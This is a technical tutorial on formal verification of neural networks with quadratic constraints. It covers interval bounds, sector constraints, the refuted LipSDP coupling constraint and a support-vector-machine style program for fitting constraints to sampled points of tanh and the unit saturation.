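# Fitting and certifying quadratic constraints for neural network verification

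## Neural networks, verification and quadratic constraints

Neural network verification means proving mathematically which outputs a trained network can and cannot produce. The proofs are hard because a network composes many small nonlinear functions. A common approach is to replace each function with simpler facts about it. One such fact is a quadratic constraint, an inequality of degree two that every input-output pair of the function satisfies.

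Before anyone applied quadratic constraints to neural networks, control engineers used them mostly to describe parts of a system that were nonlinear, changed over time or had uncertain parameters. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, adapted them to networks and derived the constraints by hand from broad properties such as a bounded slope. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead used a computer to find the constraints from sampled points.

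### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function of one variable, the activation function. Write u for the vector of network inputs and set y⁰ = u. Layer ℓ then computes

$$x^{\ell} = W^{\ell} y^{\ell-1} + b^{\ell}, \qquad y^{\ell} = \sigma(x^{\ell}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

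and the network's output is

$$f(u) = W^{L+1} y^{L} + b^{L+1}.$$

Training fixes the weights in the matrices W and the constants in the vectors b. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately, and each entry is one neuron, with input x and output y. Apart from σ, the network only involves multiplication by constants and addition, so all the difficulty in verification comes from the activation functions.

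Three activation functions matter here. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The unit saturation returns x on [−1, 1], −1 below that interval and 1 above it. It looks like tanh with corners instead of smooth bends, and engineers know it as the behaviour of a motor or valve that has reached its limit. Because it consists of three straight pieces, one can check claims about it by hand.

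### What a verifier has to prove

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs and a safe region of outputs. The task is to prove that f(u) lies in the safe region for every u in the input set. In image classification, the input set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε per pixel, and the output is safe if the label stays the same.

A widely used example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe each network as having five inputs for the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, the smallest of which selects the advice. One standard property requires the first output to stay at or below 1500 over a specified set of inputs.

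Running the network on many inputs cannot settle such a question. A grid with 100 values along each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points, and the network could still violate the property between them. A search that follows the gradient of the output uphill towards a violation does better than a grid, but it can get stuck at a local maximum. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas point out in their 2021 tutorial, *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, that a search which finds no violation therefore does not guarantee that none exists.

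Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to misclassify preselected inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted error that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 genuine counterexamples that a tester relying on those attacks would have missed.

### Sound overapproximation

Computing the exact set of outputs is usually too expensive, so most verifiers compute an overapproximation: a larger, simpler set that contains every true output and possibly others. If the larger set fits inside the safe region, the true outputs do too. A method is sound if it never excludes a value the network can produce. (Software can fall short of the mathematics behind it. The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.)

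An overapproximation can be sound but too loose to prove anything, as when it includes all real numbers. Suppose a network is safe when its output stays at or below 2.5, and its true maximum is 2. A verifier that computes an upper bound of 4 is correct, but it cannot certify the network, because the bound allows outputs between 2.5 and 4 that never occur. It has not found a violation either, so it must answer "unknown" even though the network is safe. Exact methods for ReLU networks always reach a verdict given enough time, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Much of the research on verification is therefore about making overapproximations tighter while keeping the computation manageable.

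### Interval arithmetic

The overapproximation that takes the least computation gives each neuron an interval. Albarghouthi (2021) sets out the rules for computing these intervals in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. For a weighted sum, each weight is multiplied by both ends of the corresponding interval. The smaller products add up to the lower bound, and the larger ones add up to the upper bound. For an increasing activation function, the bounds are the function's values at the two ends of its input interval.

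Take a network with two inputs, u₁ and u₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two ReLU neurons with

x₁ = u₁ + u₂ and x₂ = u₁ − u₂.

Let the output be f = y₁ + y₂. The rules give the preactivation bounds −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, which are intervals known to contain each neuron's input for every allowed network input. ReLU maps both intervals to [0, 2], and adding them gives 0 ≤ f ≤ 4.

The true maximum is 2. For y₁ to reach 2, both inputs must equal 1, and then x₂ = 0 and y₂ = 0. Interval arithmetic does not track this link between the two neurons, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds a number to its own negative. The output is always 0, but for inputs in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. The overestimate grows with depth because each layer starts from the inflated boxes of the layer before. Khalife and colleagues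 call this the wrapping effect.

Preactivation bounds that are too loose to prove the property by themselves are still useful, because they limit the interval on which the activation function must be described. If a neuron's input always stays in [−2, 2], the description only has to hold on that interval, and it can be much tighter than one that must hold on the whole real line.

### Quadratic constraints

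The graph of an activation function is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y equal to the function's value at x. A quadratic constraint (QC) is an inequality q(x, y) ≥ 0, with q of degree at most two, that holds at every point of the graph. Such a q has six coefficients:

$$q(x,y) = c_1 x^2 + c_2 y^2 + c_3 xy + c_4 x + c_5 y + c_6.$$

The same function in matrix form is

$$q(x,y) = \begin{bmatrix} x & y & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} c_1 & c_3/2 & c_4/2 \\ c_3/2 & c_2 & c_5/2 \\ c_4/2 & c_5/2 & c_6 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

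The mixed coefficients appear halved because the matrix is symmetric. When preactivation bounds are available, the inequality need only hold on the part of the graph where the preactivation lies within them.

The points where q = 0 typically form a conic (an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a pair of straight lines), and the constraint allows the points on one side of it. For example, the unit saturation on [−5, 5] takes values in [−1, 1], so it satisfies 1 − y² ≥ 0. The conic is the pair of lines y = −1 and y = 1, and the region is the strip between them, whose area of 20 makes it a poor description of a curve. The saturation also satisfies the sector constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0, which confines the graph to the double wedge between the lines y = 0 and y = x. The wedge alone is worse than the strip, with an area of 25. But the graph lies in both regions and therefore in their overlap, which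 has an area of only 9.

A curved boundary can do better. Consider the parabola constraint

$$q(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^2 + x - y \ge 0.$$

The inequality q ≥ 0 holds on all three pieces of the saturation. On the left piece, y = −1 and q equals the square (x/2 + 1)². On the middle piece, y = x and q equals x²/4, which is also a square. On the right piece, y = 1 and q increases from 1/4 at x = 1. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the saturation unchanged, so the mirrored inequality x²/4 − x + y ≥ 0 also holds. Adding both parabolas to the strip and the wedge reduces the area from 9 to about 3.7, and at x = 2 and x = −2 the four constraints together allow only the true value of y.

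The four constraints are much looser at the ends of the interval. At x = 5 they allow every y from 0 to 1, although the saturation equals 1 there. Other quadratic constraints would exclude the incorrect values, and more can be added as long as they are worth the extra computation. Khalife and colleagues chose five for the saturation on [−5, 5] and nine for tanh on [−20, 20].

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

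Most verifiers in use today enclose each activation function between two straight lines rather than quadratics, with one line above the curve and one below it over the neuron's preactivation bounds. *CROWN*, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), provides such lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and the paper also mentions quadratic approximations as an extension. Scaling and adding linear functions gives another linear function, so a verifier can carry these bounds through all the layers and end with two linear functions of the network's input that bound its output from above and below.

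In the two-neuron example, the best upper line for ReLU on [−2, 2] is y ≤ (x + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons cancels u₂ and gives f ≤ u₁ + 2, so f ≤ 3. The linear bounds preserve some of the link between the neurons that the interval bounds lose, but 3 is still too large to prove f ≤ 2.5.

The usual remedy is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each separately, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two ways to split. A verifier can cut the input set into pieces, or it can take a ReLU neuron whose input might have either sign and treat the two signs as separate cases. In the example, cutting the input set at u₁ = 0 gives a bound of 4/3 on the half with u₁ ≤ 0, but the bound on the other half is 8/3, which is still too high. Cutting that other half at u₂ = 0 gives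 a bound of exactly 2.5 on each of its two pieces, which proves the property.

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 contest again combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, with α,β-CROWN in first place. However, the number of pieces can grow very large with this approach. On six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Tighter bounds on each piece reduce the number of pieces needed, which is one reason to consider nonlinear bounds.

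### What quadratics add, and what an SDP is

Every ReLU neuron satisfies y² = xy, since either y = 0 or y = x. Add this equation for the two neurons of the example, and write s for y₁ + y₂ (which is the output f) and d for y₁ − y₂. After doubling both sides, the result is

$$s^2 + d^2 = 2u_1 s + 2u_2 d.$$

Since u₁ ≤ 1 and s ≥ 0, 2u₁s is at most 2s. Since (d − u₂)² ≥ 0, 2u₂d − d² is at most u₂², which is at most 1. So s² ≤ 2s + 1, which means s ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves f ≤ 2.5 without splitting, whereas the straight-line bounds only proved f ≤ 3.

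Searching for such combinations by hand would be impractical in a network of 300 neurons, but the search can be written as a semidefinite program (SDP). This is an optimisation problem in which the entries of a symmetric matrix depend linearly on the unknowns, and the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues (or, in the mirrored version, no positive ones). For instance, the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and t elsewhere has eigenvalues 1 + t and 1 − t, so the condition is −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The condition suits quadratics because a symmetric matrix M has no positive eigenvalues exactly when vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v. An SDP is also convex, so a solver cannot get trapped in a local optimum as a search for counterexamples can.

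The 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab and colleagues describes semidefinite methods as tighter but slower than linear ones, and the matrix grows with the number of neurons. An SDP also cannot make up for poor constraints, since the bound it finds depends on how closely they enclose the activation function.

Khalife and colleagues first fit the six coefficients of a quadratic to sampled points, some on the graph and some off it. They then try to prove that this candidate is nonnegative on the whole graph over the stated domain. It becomes a verified constraint only if they succeed.

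## Constraints derived by hand, and where they are loose or wrong

Hand-derived constraints come from robust control, the branch of control engineering used to prove that a feedback system is stable even when some component is not known exactly. For example, a saturating motor may be hard to model, but its output always lies between zero and the demanded value, which is enough for some proofs.

When Fazlyab and colleagues adapted these constraints to networks, they added a constant 1 to the vector on either side of the matrix, so that a constraint could contain linear and constant terms as well as squares and products. Without the 1, this form could not express the inequality 1 − y² ≥ 0, which bounds the output y of tanh between −1 and 1.

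### Four properties and their inequalities

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which lies between 0 and 1. The slope of a chord between two points of the graph is the average of the derivative along the way, so it also lies between 0 and 1. More generally, a function is slope-restricted on [α, β] if any two distinct points (x, y) and (x′, y′) of its graph satisfy

$$\alpha \le \frac{y-y'}{x-x'} \le \beta.$$

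The chord slope minus α is then nonnegative, and so is β minus the chord slope. Multiplying the two together, and then by (x − x′)² to clear the fractions, gives a quadratic inequality:

$$\big(y-y'-\alpha(x-x')\big)\big(\beta(x-x')-(y-y')\big) \ge 0.$$

ReLU, tanh and the unit saturation are slope-restricted on [0, 1]. Fazlyab and colleagues list the same interval for the logistic sigmoid. That interval is valid but looser than necessary, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

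If the function passes through the origin, one of the two points can be (0, 0). The result is the sector constraint

$$(y-\alpha x)(\beta x-y) \ge 0,$$

which confines the graph to the double wedge between the lines y = αx and y = βx. With α = 0 and β = 1 it is the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 that the unit saturation satisfied earlier. A sector is weaker than a slope restriction, because a function can stay inside the wedge and still oscillate as steeply as it likes.

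The bounded-output constraint is simpler. If y always lies between m and M, then (y − m)(M − y) ≥ 0. Setting m = −1 and M = 1 gives the familiar 1 − y² ≥ 0.

The last property concerns two neurons at once. If neurons 1 and 2 share an activation function, the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) lie on the same graph, so the slope restriction applies to them as a pair. For a function with slopes in [0, 1] this gives

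$$(y_1-y_2)\big((x_1-x_2)-(y_1-y_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

Suppose two tanh neurons receive the same input and the network subtracts one output from the other, so the true result is always 0. At x = 2, separate sector constraints allow each output to be anything from 0 to 2, so the difference could range from −2 to 2. The coupled constraint reduces to −(y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if the two outputs are equal.

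Fazlyab and colleagues expect this coupling to help most in deep networks, since it can link neurons in different layers. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network form 44,850 pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, left these constraints out for that reason, and because their method saves time by relying on the other constraints linking only neighbouring layers.

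### Why these constraints are loose for tanh

These derivations use very little of the shape of tanh. The unit saturation also passes through the origin, has slopes between 0 and 1 and stays between −1 and 1, so it satisfies all the same constraints. Any constraints that both functions satisfy must allow y = 1 at x = 1, where tanh is only 0.762. Khalife and colleagues argue for fitting constraints instead, partly because those derived by hand are not tailored to a particular function and interval.

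The global sector, which holds for every real x, is especially loose far from the origin. At x = 5, even with the output bound added, it allows every y from 0 to 1, just as for the saturation. The graph of ReLU lies on the boundary of the wedge, so ReLU satisfies y² = xy, but the graph of tanh touches that boundary only at the origin.

### Local sectors

Preactivation bounds allow a narrower wedge. The slope of the line from the origin to a point on the tanh curve is tanh(x)/x. This ratio approaches 1 near x = 0 and falls steadily as x moves away in either direction. On an interval [a, b] of positive numbers it is therefore largest at a and smallest at b, and the local sector has slopes

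$$\alpha = \frac{\tanh b}{b}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\tanh a}{a}.$$

On [1, 3], the local sector has slopes of about 0.332 and 0.762. At x = 2, where tanh is 0.964, it allows y from 0.663 to 1.523, while the global sector allows 0 to 2. Over the whole interval, the allowed area is 4 for the global sector and 1.72 for the local one.

If the interval contains zero, β is 1 and α is the smaller of the two ratios at the endpoints. Fazlyab and colleagues give one formula for all intervals that do not cross zero, but it is correct only for nonnegative ones. On [−3, −1] it returns α = 0.762 and β = 0.332, which violates the requirement that α ≤ β. The quadratic constraint is unaffected, because swapping α and β leaves the product (y − αx)(βx − y) unchanged. A program that uses the two slopes separately, or checks their order, would need them in the correct order. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction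 Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) treats positive, negative and mixed intervals as separate cases and swaps the endpoints when the sign changes.

A local sector improves less on the global sector when the interval around zero is wide. On [−5, 5], the lower slope rises only from 0 to 0.2. On [−20, 20], it is 0.05, so the local sector is nearly the same as the global one.

### Moving the centre

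Even on [1, 3], the local sector is a poor description. Interval arithmetic alone confines y to the range from 0.762 to 0.995, giving a rectangle with an area of 0.47, about a quarter of the sector's. The sector is larger because both its lines must pass through the origin, which lies outside the interval, so they are already apart where the interval begins.

Nothing in the slope restriction requires the fixed point to be the origin. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used any point (x\*, y\*) of the graph as the centre. Their offset local sector is

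$$\big(y-y^*-\alpha(x-x^*)\big)\big(\beta(x-x^*)-(y-y^*)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } a \le x \le b.$$

For tanh, they set α to the smaller of the slopes of the two chords from the centre to the ends of the interval. They start with β = 1 and note that it can be tightened. On [1, 3] with the centre at x\* = 2, α is 0.031, and β = 1 gives a sector of area 0.97. The steepest chord from that centre has a slope of only 0.202, and using this slope as β reduces the area to 0.17, which is a tenth of the area of the sector centred at the origin and well below that of the rectangle.

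Yin and colleagues moved the centre for a different reason. They wanted to prove that a physical system, such as an inverted pendulum, returns to its resting state when a neural network controls it. At rest, each neuron has some fixed input x\*, usually not zero. A sector centred at x\* allows only the correct output there, so the constraint is exact at the resting state.

Local constraints hold only while the neuron's input stays in the assumed interval. In a feedback loop, the network's output affects its later inputs, so Yin and colleagues also had to prove that the neurons' inputs stay in their intervals. They added a condition on the set of starting states that keeps the first layer's inputs within their bounds, and the bounds for later layers follow from those.

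### Several sectors at once

Each offset sector is exact at its own centre, so using several of them fixes the curve at several points. Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate this with three intersecting sectors around tanh but give no rule for placing them.

Newton and Papachristodoulou give a construction for two sectors. The user picks a positive number x_m, and the right-hand sector is centred on the curve at x_m. Its steeper line passes through the centre and is tangent to the curve at a second point further left, which the user has to find numerically. Its shallower line runs from the centre to the point of the curve at the upper end of the interval. These are the steepest and shallowest chords from the centre, at least on an interval symmetric about zero. The left-hand sector is the mirror image, with its centre at −x_m.

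For tanh on [−5, 5] with x_m = 1, the tangent point is at about x = −0.46 and the two slopes are 0.816 and 0.060. The sectors follow the curve closely between −1 and 1 but spread apart beyond their centres, and at x = 5 they would still allow y to be about 4. They therefore need the output bound as well. The areas compare as follows:

| Constraints on tanh over [−5, 5] | Allowed area |
|---|---|
| Global sector | 25 |
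| Global sector and output bound | 9 |
| Local sector and output bound | 4.0 |
| Two sectors centred at ±1 and output bound | 1.1 |

Using a pair of sectors doubles the number of sector inequalities per neuron, so the optimisation problem takes more computation to solve. In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) present the single local sector and the pair as alternatives, and say that the pair can do better when the preactivation bounds are wide.

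Each of these single-neuron constraints is a product of two linear expressions, so the region it allows has straight edges. A sum of several with nonnegative weights can have a curved boundary, but it excludes no point that satisfies all of them. Following a smooth curve more closely with these constraints takes more sectors, and someone has to choose where to centre them.

### The LipSDP error

A loose constraint makes a verifier less precise, but a false one can make it certify something untrue. This happened with a method for bounding Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. When it is small, small changes to the input have small effects on the output.

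Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which computes upper bounds on L by semidefinite programming. It compares two runs of the same network on different inputs. Write Δx₁ for the change in neuron 1's input between the two runs and Δy₁ for the change in its output, and similarly for neuron 2. For an activation function with slopes in [0, 1], the slope restriction gives

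$$\Delta y_1(\Delta x_1-\Delta y_1) \ge 0,$$

and the same for neuron 2. These constraints are valid, since each compares two points on one graph. The paper also claimed a coupled version:

$$(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)\big((\Delta x_1-\Delta x_2)-(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

It looks like the coupling constraint from before, with changes in place of values, but it is false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted it with two ReLU neurons. In the first run the neurons receive 0 and 1, and in the second they receive −1.5 and 0. The outputs are 0 and 1 in the first run and 0 and 0 in the second. So Δx₁ = 1.5, Δx₂ = 1, Δy₁ = 0 and Δy₂ = 1, and the left-hand side is

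$$(0-1)\big((1.5-1)-(0-1)\big) = -1.5.$$

The matrix form in both papers doubles the product to −3. Pauli and colleagues give −2, but this error doesn't affect the conclusion because any negative value refutes the claim.

In their proof, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues first established a coupling result for a single function applied to every neuron. They then mistakenly applied it to the functions that turn a change in a neuron's input into a change in its output, which depend on where each neuron starts. In the ReLU example, going from the second run to the first, neuron 1 starts at −1.5, so its output stays at zero until its input has risen by 1.5. Neuron 2 starts at 0, so its output rises immediately. The points (1.5, 0) and (1, 1) therefore lie on different curves, and the line between them has a slope of −2. The coupling constraint in the verification paper of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas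 is not affected, because it compares two neurons within one run, where both points lie on the same graph.

Pauli and colleagues then showed that the error can produce a badly wrong certificate. Their network has one input u and two tanh neurons:

$$f(u) = -\tanh(-u-1)+\tanh(-u+1)-0.5.$$

Between −π/2 and π/2, the network approximates the cosine to within 0.0843, and its slope reaches about 0.93 in absolute value. Changing u changes both neurons' inputs by the same amount, so Δx₁ = Δx₂. The false constraint then becomes −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0, which requires Δy₁ = Δy₂. Since the network's output changes by Δy₂ − Δy₁, the constraint implies that the output never changes, and LipSDP accepts every positive number as an upper bound on L. Δy₁ and Δy₂ actually differ because the biases put the two neurons on different parts of the tanh curve. At u = 1, for example, neuron 2 is at the steep centre, while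 neuron 1 is at −2, where the curve is nearly flat.

The valid version uses only the constraints on individual neurons, so in LipSDP's notation the multiplier matrix T must be diagonal. This rules out LipSDP-Network, which couples pairs of neurons, but leaves LipSDP-Neuron, with one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, with one per layer. For the cosine network, the diagonal version gives a bound of exactly 1, which is close to the true 0.93 and better than the 2 from multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices. Later work such as *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) states the constraint with diagonal matrices only.

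The original experiments were unlikely to expose the error. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues reported that the fully coupled version gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower estimate, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which made the bounds look accurate. In the cosine network that product is (−1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = 0, so the false bound would also have been almost equal to the lower estimate.

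## Fitting a candidate quadratic to sampled points

To tailor a constraint to one function and interval, Khalife and colleagues start from points on the curve itself. This works because the value of a quadratic at any fixed point is a linear function of its coefficients. At (−2, −1), for example,

$$q(-2,-1) = 4c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 - 2c_4 - c_5 + c_6.$$

Requiring q to be positive or negative at a sampled point gives a linear inequality in q's six unknown coefficients. A fit combines many such inequalities, some at points that the constraint must allow and others at points that it should exclude.

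### Three kinds of sample

A single quadratic cannot fit all of tanh closely, so Khalife and colleagues cover the domain with smaller intervals, called subdomains, and fit at least one candidate to each. The subdomains may overlap, and the user chooses them to isolate a feature of the graph, such as a corner or a smooth branch. A subdomain can have two candidates, one that bounds the curve from above and one from below.

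Each fit uses three kinds of sample:

- Local samples lie on the graph inside the subdomain. They shape the candidate where it is supposed to be tight, so users often place them near corners and transitions.
- Global samples lie on the graph anywhere in the domain. They are needed because a candidate fitted around x = −1 must still hold at x = 5, where a verifier will also use it.
- Exterior samples lie off the graph, where the user wants q to be negative. Points just above the curve lead to an upper-bounding candidate, and points just below it to a lower-bounding one.

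### The quadratic program

Write φ(x, y) for the vector (x², y², xy, x, y, 1) and c for the vector of coefficients, so that q(x, y) = cᵀφ(x, y). For one subdomain, the fit solves

$$\min_{c,\,\xi,\,\eta}\;\; \frac{\rho}{2}\|c\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\sum_j \xi_j^{\text{loc}} + \lambda_{\text{g}}\sum_j \xi_j^{\text{g}} + \lambda_{\text{ext}}\sum_j \eta_j$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
c^{\mathsf T}\phi(z_j^{\text{loc}}) &\ge \bar\gamma - \xi_j^{\text{loc}} && \text{at each local sample,}\\
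c^{\mathsf T}\phi(z_j^{\text{g}}) &\ge \bar\gamma - \xi_j^{\text{g}} && \text{at each global sample,}\\
c^{\mathsf T}\phi(z_j^{\text{ext}}) &\le -\bar\gamma + \eta_j && \text{at each exterior sample,}
\end{aligned}$$

with every ξ and η nonnegative.

The positive number γ̄ is the margin. Ideally, q is at least γ̄ at every sample on the graph and at most −γ̄ at every exterior sample.

The slacks ξ and η measure how far each sample falls short of that ideal. If γ̄ is 0.01 and q is 0.004 at some point of the graph, the slack is 0.006 and q still has the right sign. If the slack were above 0.01, q would be negative there and the candidate would exclude a true input-output pair. A slack above 0.01 at an exterior sample does less harm, because the candidate then only allows a point that the user hoped to exclude.

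Slack is necessary because the user's requirements may be impossible to satisfy. For example, no quadratic can exclude every point just above a curve with several bends while allowing the curve itself. In such cases, the program would have no solution without slack. With slack, the solver returns a compromise that depends on the weights λ, which set the penalty per unit of slack for each kind of sample.

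The remaining term, ρ/2 times the squared length of c, penalises large coefficients. It also makes the best c unique, so the same samples and settings always give the same candidate. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a solver finds the global optimum.

Leaving out the exterior samples makes the fit useless. Suppose the origin, which lies on the graphs of both tanh and the saturation, is one of the global samples. Its inequality is c₆ ≥ γ̄. The constant function q = γ̄ satisfies this and every other inequality on the graph, and no shorter coefficient vector does. At the published weights, the penalty for using slack far outweighs any reduction in the coefficient term, so this constant function is the optimal solution, and it allows every point of the plane.

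Leaving out the margin is just as bad. If γ̄ is zero, setting all six coefficients to zero satisfies every inequality with no penalty, and q ≥ 0 again holds everywhere.

Having a margin matters more than its size. Dividing c and all the slacks by γ̄ gives an equivalent program with a margin of 1 and a coefficient penalty of ργ̄ in place of ρ. Since multiplying q by a positive number does not change the region where q ≥ 0, only the product ργ̄ affects the result, for given weights. This product is 10⁻⁵ in the published fit for tanh and 10⁻⁶ in the one for the saturation. Both values are far smaller than the weights, which are between 1 and 10, so the solution has slack almost only where it is unavoidable, and the coefficient penalty mostly selects among candidates that fit the samples about equally well.

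Each sample adds one slack variable and one inequality, so the program grows linearly with the number of samples. With 5,000 global samples, it has at least 5,006 unknowns, of which only six describe the quadratic.

### A fit with a handful of points

Take the unit saturation and look for an upper-bounding candidate near its left corner. Use three points of the graph, (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), and one exterior point, (−1, 0), which lies directly above the corner. With a margin of 1 and no slack, the inequalities are

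$$\begin{aligned}
(0,0):&\quad c_6 \ge 1\\
(-1,-1):&\quad c_1+c_2+c_3-c_4-c_5+c_6 \ge 1\\
(-2,-1):&\quad 4c_1+c_2+2c_3-2c_4-c_5+c_6 \ge 1\\
(-1,0):&\quad c_1-c_4+c_6 \le -1.
\end{aligned}$$

The shortest coefficient vector that satisfies them gives

$$q_A = \tfrac14\left(-x^2+3y^2+6xy+7x-3y+4\right).$$

This candidate has the right sign at all four points, but at (−5, −1), which is also on the graph, it equals −5. All the samples lie between x = −2 and x = 0, so nothing in the fit controls what happens further left. Adding (−5, −1) as a global sample changes the solution to

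$$q_B = \tfrac{1}{44}\left(5x^2+25y^2+58xy+93x-25y+44\right).$$

The saturation is simple enough to check this candidate by hand on the whole graph. On the left piece, where y = −1, 44q equals 5x² + 35x + 94. On the middle piece, where y = x, it equals 88x² + 68x + 44. These two quadratics have negative discriminants, so both are always positive. On the right piece, 44q equals 5x² + 151x + 44, which is positive for every x ≥ 1. The candidate is therefore nonnegative for all real x, although every sample came from [−5, 0]. Khalife and colleagues also let a user fit a candidate on one domain and prove it on a larger one.

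The margin kept q_B positive between the samples at x = −2 and x = −5, where it drops from 1 to about 0.74. If q_B had been zero at both samples, with the same curvature, it would have gone negative between them.

Now move the exterior point down to (−1, −0.5), halfway to the corner. The solution becomes

$$q_C = \tfrac{1}{91}\left(64x^2+184y^2+144xy+336x+56y+91\right).$$

The table compares the three fits. For each candidate, the last two rows give the largest y that satisfies both the candidate constraint and the output bound 1 − y² ≥ 0. The true value is −1 in both rows.

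| | q_A: no global sample | q_B: (−5, −1) added | q_C: exterior point lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| q at (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q at (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.45 | 1 |
| q at (−2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q at (−5, −1) | −5 | 1 | 9.44 |
| q at the exterior point | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Largest y allowed at x = −1 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −0.78 |
| Largest y allowed at x = −5 | none | −0.88 | 0.02 |

Lowering the exterior point made the candidate tighter at the corner but much looser at the far end. This tradeoff is the reason for using subdomains. A verifier imposes all the constraints at once, so each quadratic must be valid over the whole domain but only needs to be tight on part of it.

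The closer exterior point also requires larger coefficients. Between a graph sample and an exterior sample, q has to fall by at least twice the margin, so it must be steep when the two are close together. The length of c rises from 2.8 for q_B to 4.7 for q_C. The quadratic q_C is also invalid, because it equals −0.08 at (−0.5, −0.5), a point of the graph between two samples. More samples on the graph make such failures less likely, which is why the published fits use hundreds or thousands.

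With the published settings for the saturation, the program would give the same three quadratics multiplied by 0.001, and none of the fits would use any slack.

### The same program as a classifier

The program is a support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of labelled points. Here one class consists of points on the graph and the other of exterior points.

*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the soft margin, the version with slacks. Cortes and Vapnik wanted to separate overlapping classes with as few errors as possible, but this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. They minimised the sum of the deviations instead, which keeps the problem convex. They also described how to get a curved boundary from a method that produces only flat ones, by replacing each point with a list of features, such as its coordinates, their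 squares and their products, and separating the lists with a plane. For a point (x, y), the features of degree at most two are x², y², xy, x and y, and the sixth coefficient of q is the constant that shifts the plane.

Khalife and colleagues' program has the same form as a standard support vector machine, with two differences. It penalises all six coefficients, including that constant, which a standard support vector machine leaves unpenalised. It also uses separate weights for the three kinds of sample.

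In both, a small penalty term means a wide gap between the classes, but the gap is measured in the six-dimensional space of feature vectors φ(x, y). The planes on which q equals γ̄ and −γ̄ are 2γ̄/‖c‖ apart in that space, which is a poor guide to distances in the (x, y) plane, where the graph lies. On the tanh domain, x² reaches 400 while y² stays below 1. A coefficient of 0.01 can therefore change q by 4 when it is on x² but by less than 0.01 when it is on y², although the penalty is the same in either case. Measuring x in different units would change the fitted region.

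One variant comes closer to measuring distance in the original plane. *Newton Method for Soft Quadratic Surface Support Vector Machine with 0-1 Loss* (2026) credits it to Dagher, who fitted a quadratic surface without the kernel functions that support vector machines normally use for curved boundaries. *Quadratic Surface Support Vector Machine with L1 Norm Regularization* (2019) gives its soft-margin form. For a quadratic q(z) = ½zᵀWz + bᵀz + c, the penalty is the sum of ‖Wz + b‖² over the samples z, where Wz + b is the gradient of q at z. Where the gradient is small, q falls from γ̄ to zero over a longer distance, so the boundary lies further from the sample. Whether this penalty would give better constraints for activation functions is an open question, since a wide gap helps classify new data but makes the constraint less tight.

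Classification, the usual purpose of a support vector machine, also tolerates more error than verification does. A classifier that labels 99% of new points correctly may be excellent, but a quadratic constraint must hold on the whole graph, so a candidate that excludes 1% of it is invalid.

Verification researchers had already used the method under that stricter standard. In *NIL*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for polynomial inequalities that separate two sets of program states, such as reachable and erroneous states. In one of their examples, the first set is y ≥ x² and the second is y ≤ 0.8 − cos x. They trained a support vector machine with polynomial features on samples from both sets, which led to the inequality 15x² < 4 + 20y. This inequality holds on all of the first set and none of the second.

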